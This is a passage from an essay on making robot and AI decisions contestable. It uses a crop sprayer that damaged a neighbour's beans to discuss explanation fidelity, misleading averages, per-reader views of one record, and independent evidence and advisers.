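fidelity = 1 − (cases where they disagree / all cases)

An explanation can closely match a model's decisions without mentioning the factor the model actually uses, provided that the factors it does mention vary along with that one. Suppose the sprayer's software opens the boundary nozzles whenever the job is running late, but the contractor states that it opens them when the wind is below 4 metres per second. On 99 of 100 nights, the two rules give the same result. On the other night, the job was late and the wind was 6.8 metres per second, so the nozzles opened although the stated rule would have kept them closed. The contractor's explanation has a fidelity of 99%, but it is wrong about the night the beans were damaged.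 Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even with perfect fidelity if the real factor and the stated one always coincide.

The neighbour should therefore ask whether an explanation fits the disputed night, and give little weight to how well it fits in general. Asking further questions may also help. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted the model. The group was very small, but the result supports letting affected people ask questions instead of sending them a finished statement.

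| Study | Trust | Understanding | Ability to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winikoff | Measured | Participants rated their own | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues, online study | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Measured, as willingness to deploy | Not measured | Not measured |

Winikoff cites an experiment on self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues that comes closest to testing whether people can contest what a robot did. People given contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than people given ordinary "why" explanations, though they did not understand the vehicle significantly better. This result is more encouraging for the neighbour than any of the trust scores.

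Researchers could test directly what people can do with a record by giving them one from a night's spraying that contains a planted mistake, such as a wind limit raised without permission. Some participants would get only the log, some would also get an explanation, and some would get an adviser. The researchers would count how many found the mistake, how many asked a question that exposed it, and how many persuaded a mock tribunal to order a correction. They should include some records with no mistake, to check that participants were not objecting to everything.

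### One record, several views

The neighbour, an inspector and a software developer can't all work from the same document. Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views for different readers, all linked to one source record and one identifier for each action. For the sprayer, the views might look like this:

| Reader | What their view of job 2217 contains |
|---|---|
| Software developer | Every camera frame, score, command and error |
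| Contractor's supervisor | Current faults, and alerts that need a person's attention |
| Inspector | Who authorised the job, the limits in force, any changes to them and the software version |
| Neighbour | What the sprayer did near her boundary, on whose authority, which firm is responsible and how to object |

The shared job number lets these people check that they are discussing the same event. Without it, a person may have access to a formal complaints procedure but no way to specify which action she is complaining about.

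*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) supports separate views of a record, though it studies generative AI rather than robots. It argues that generative AI systems have too many uses and users for a single transparency standard to suit them all. It also finds that information about a system's outputs is not enough, because people want to know who built the system and who is accountable. In the sprayer's case, the neighbour would get a firm's name and address along with an account of the nozzle settings.

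The main danger is that whoever writes the summary can leave out what matters. Suppose the wind was 6.8 metres per second during the ten minutes near the boundary and 3.5 for the other 470 minutes of the night. The average is

(10 × 6.8 + 470 × 3.5) / 480 ≈ 3.6 metres per second

The contractor could truthfully report an average wind of 3.6, below even the original limit of 4, and the neighbour might give up. Similarly, Cruise's early reports on its San Francisco crash described the collision but omitted the dragging.

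Sending the neighbour the full record would not solve the problem, because she might never find the ten minutes that matter and, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, the record may expose sensitive data. A regulator should instead decide, before any dispute arises, what a neighbour will be shown. It could require the highest wind speed within 50 metres of a boundary, the wind limit in force and the time that limit was last changed. Each figure should refer to the records behind it, so that her expert could request them and recalculate the figure.

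Winfield and colleagues report a debate during the drafting of IEEE 7001 over whether providing a log is enough or whether the system should also put it in context. Context makes a log easier to use, but the system must interpret events to supply it, and may introduce bias or errors. For a neighbour with no technical training, the context is probably worth that risk as long as the original records remain available.

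### Evidence that affected people gather

Affected people can also collect their own evidence, so they depend less on the firm's account. For example, a camera on a school bus could film a driverless car passing while children get off. The footage could show the car, the time and the bus's stop sign, so the school would not need the operator's log to prove that the car had passed.

Proving a violation may not prevent further ones. Waymo paid the Austin school district's tickets, but its cars kept committing violations. In Cranefield and Oren's terms for remedies, the district obtained a sanction but no guarantee of non-repetition. Such a guarantee might involve new monitoring, better procedures and full public disclosure of what went wrong.

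Outside evidence can also fill gaps in a published record. Electrek's journalists did this by matching Tesla's redacted crash reports to local news. The most useful evidence for the neighbour would be photographs of the beans before and after the spraying, leaf samples and a note of when she first saw damage. She should collect these quickly because the herbicide breaks down.

The contractor can question her evidence just as she can question the log. It might say that she took the photographs in a different field or a different week. She could answer much of this by sending the photographs to the inspectorate on the day she takes them, so that an outsider has a dated copy, and by having an inspector take the samples. The photographs could also help to clear the contractor if they showed yellow leaves two days before the sprayer arrived.

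Gathering proof also costs money. The Chinese farmer who lost his fox nuts won five times what he had spent to establish the cause. But for a loss of €600, one laboratory test and a day of an expert's time could cost more than the claim is worth.

### Advisers and a say in what is recorded

People who lose small amounts need shared help with reading logs. An inspectorate could employ an adviser to do this for anyone with a plausible complaint, funded by a fee that operators pay on each robot. An annual fee of €40 on each of 500 sprayers in a region would raise €20,000 a year, enough for 40 days of advice at €500 a day. The inspectorate should appoint the adviser, because one chosen by the operators might be reluctant to find fault with them.

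An adviser could find the ten minutes in the record when the machine was near the boundary, correct the timestamps and draft the questions about the wind limit. The neighbour would still need a decision from the court or inspectorate. For small claims, either could follow the example of the Chinese judge who visited a damaged rice field with technicians and settled the case the same day.

Help after the event can't recover data the sprayer never stored, so affected people also need a say in what it records. Winfield and colleagues write that the drafters of IEEE 7001 sometimes struggled to foresee what people would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require. Asking affected people would be a sensible start. Neighbours might want the sprayer to record its distance from the boundary, and beekeepers might want a record of when it passes a hive. In Yatsushiro, beekeepers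 already share the locations of their hives with the people who organise spraying.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* similarly calls for participatory design methods to cover a system's governance as well as its explanations. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that documents about responsible AI do not automatically serve the aims of lawyers and civil-society groups. A list of required data written only by engineers could have the same fault.

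Employees should take part too. Shi and DiFranzo also cite work by Chappidi and colleagues showing that records kept for accountability can change how people work, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. A neighbour might ask for the name of whoever changed the wind limit, while the contractor's staff might prefer the record to show a code that only the inspectorate can match to a person.

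A consultation before the spraying season could settle such details in time to change the recorder's settings. The inspectorate should have to publish its reasons when it rejects a request, so neighbours can challenge the decision before anything goes wrong in the field.
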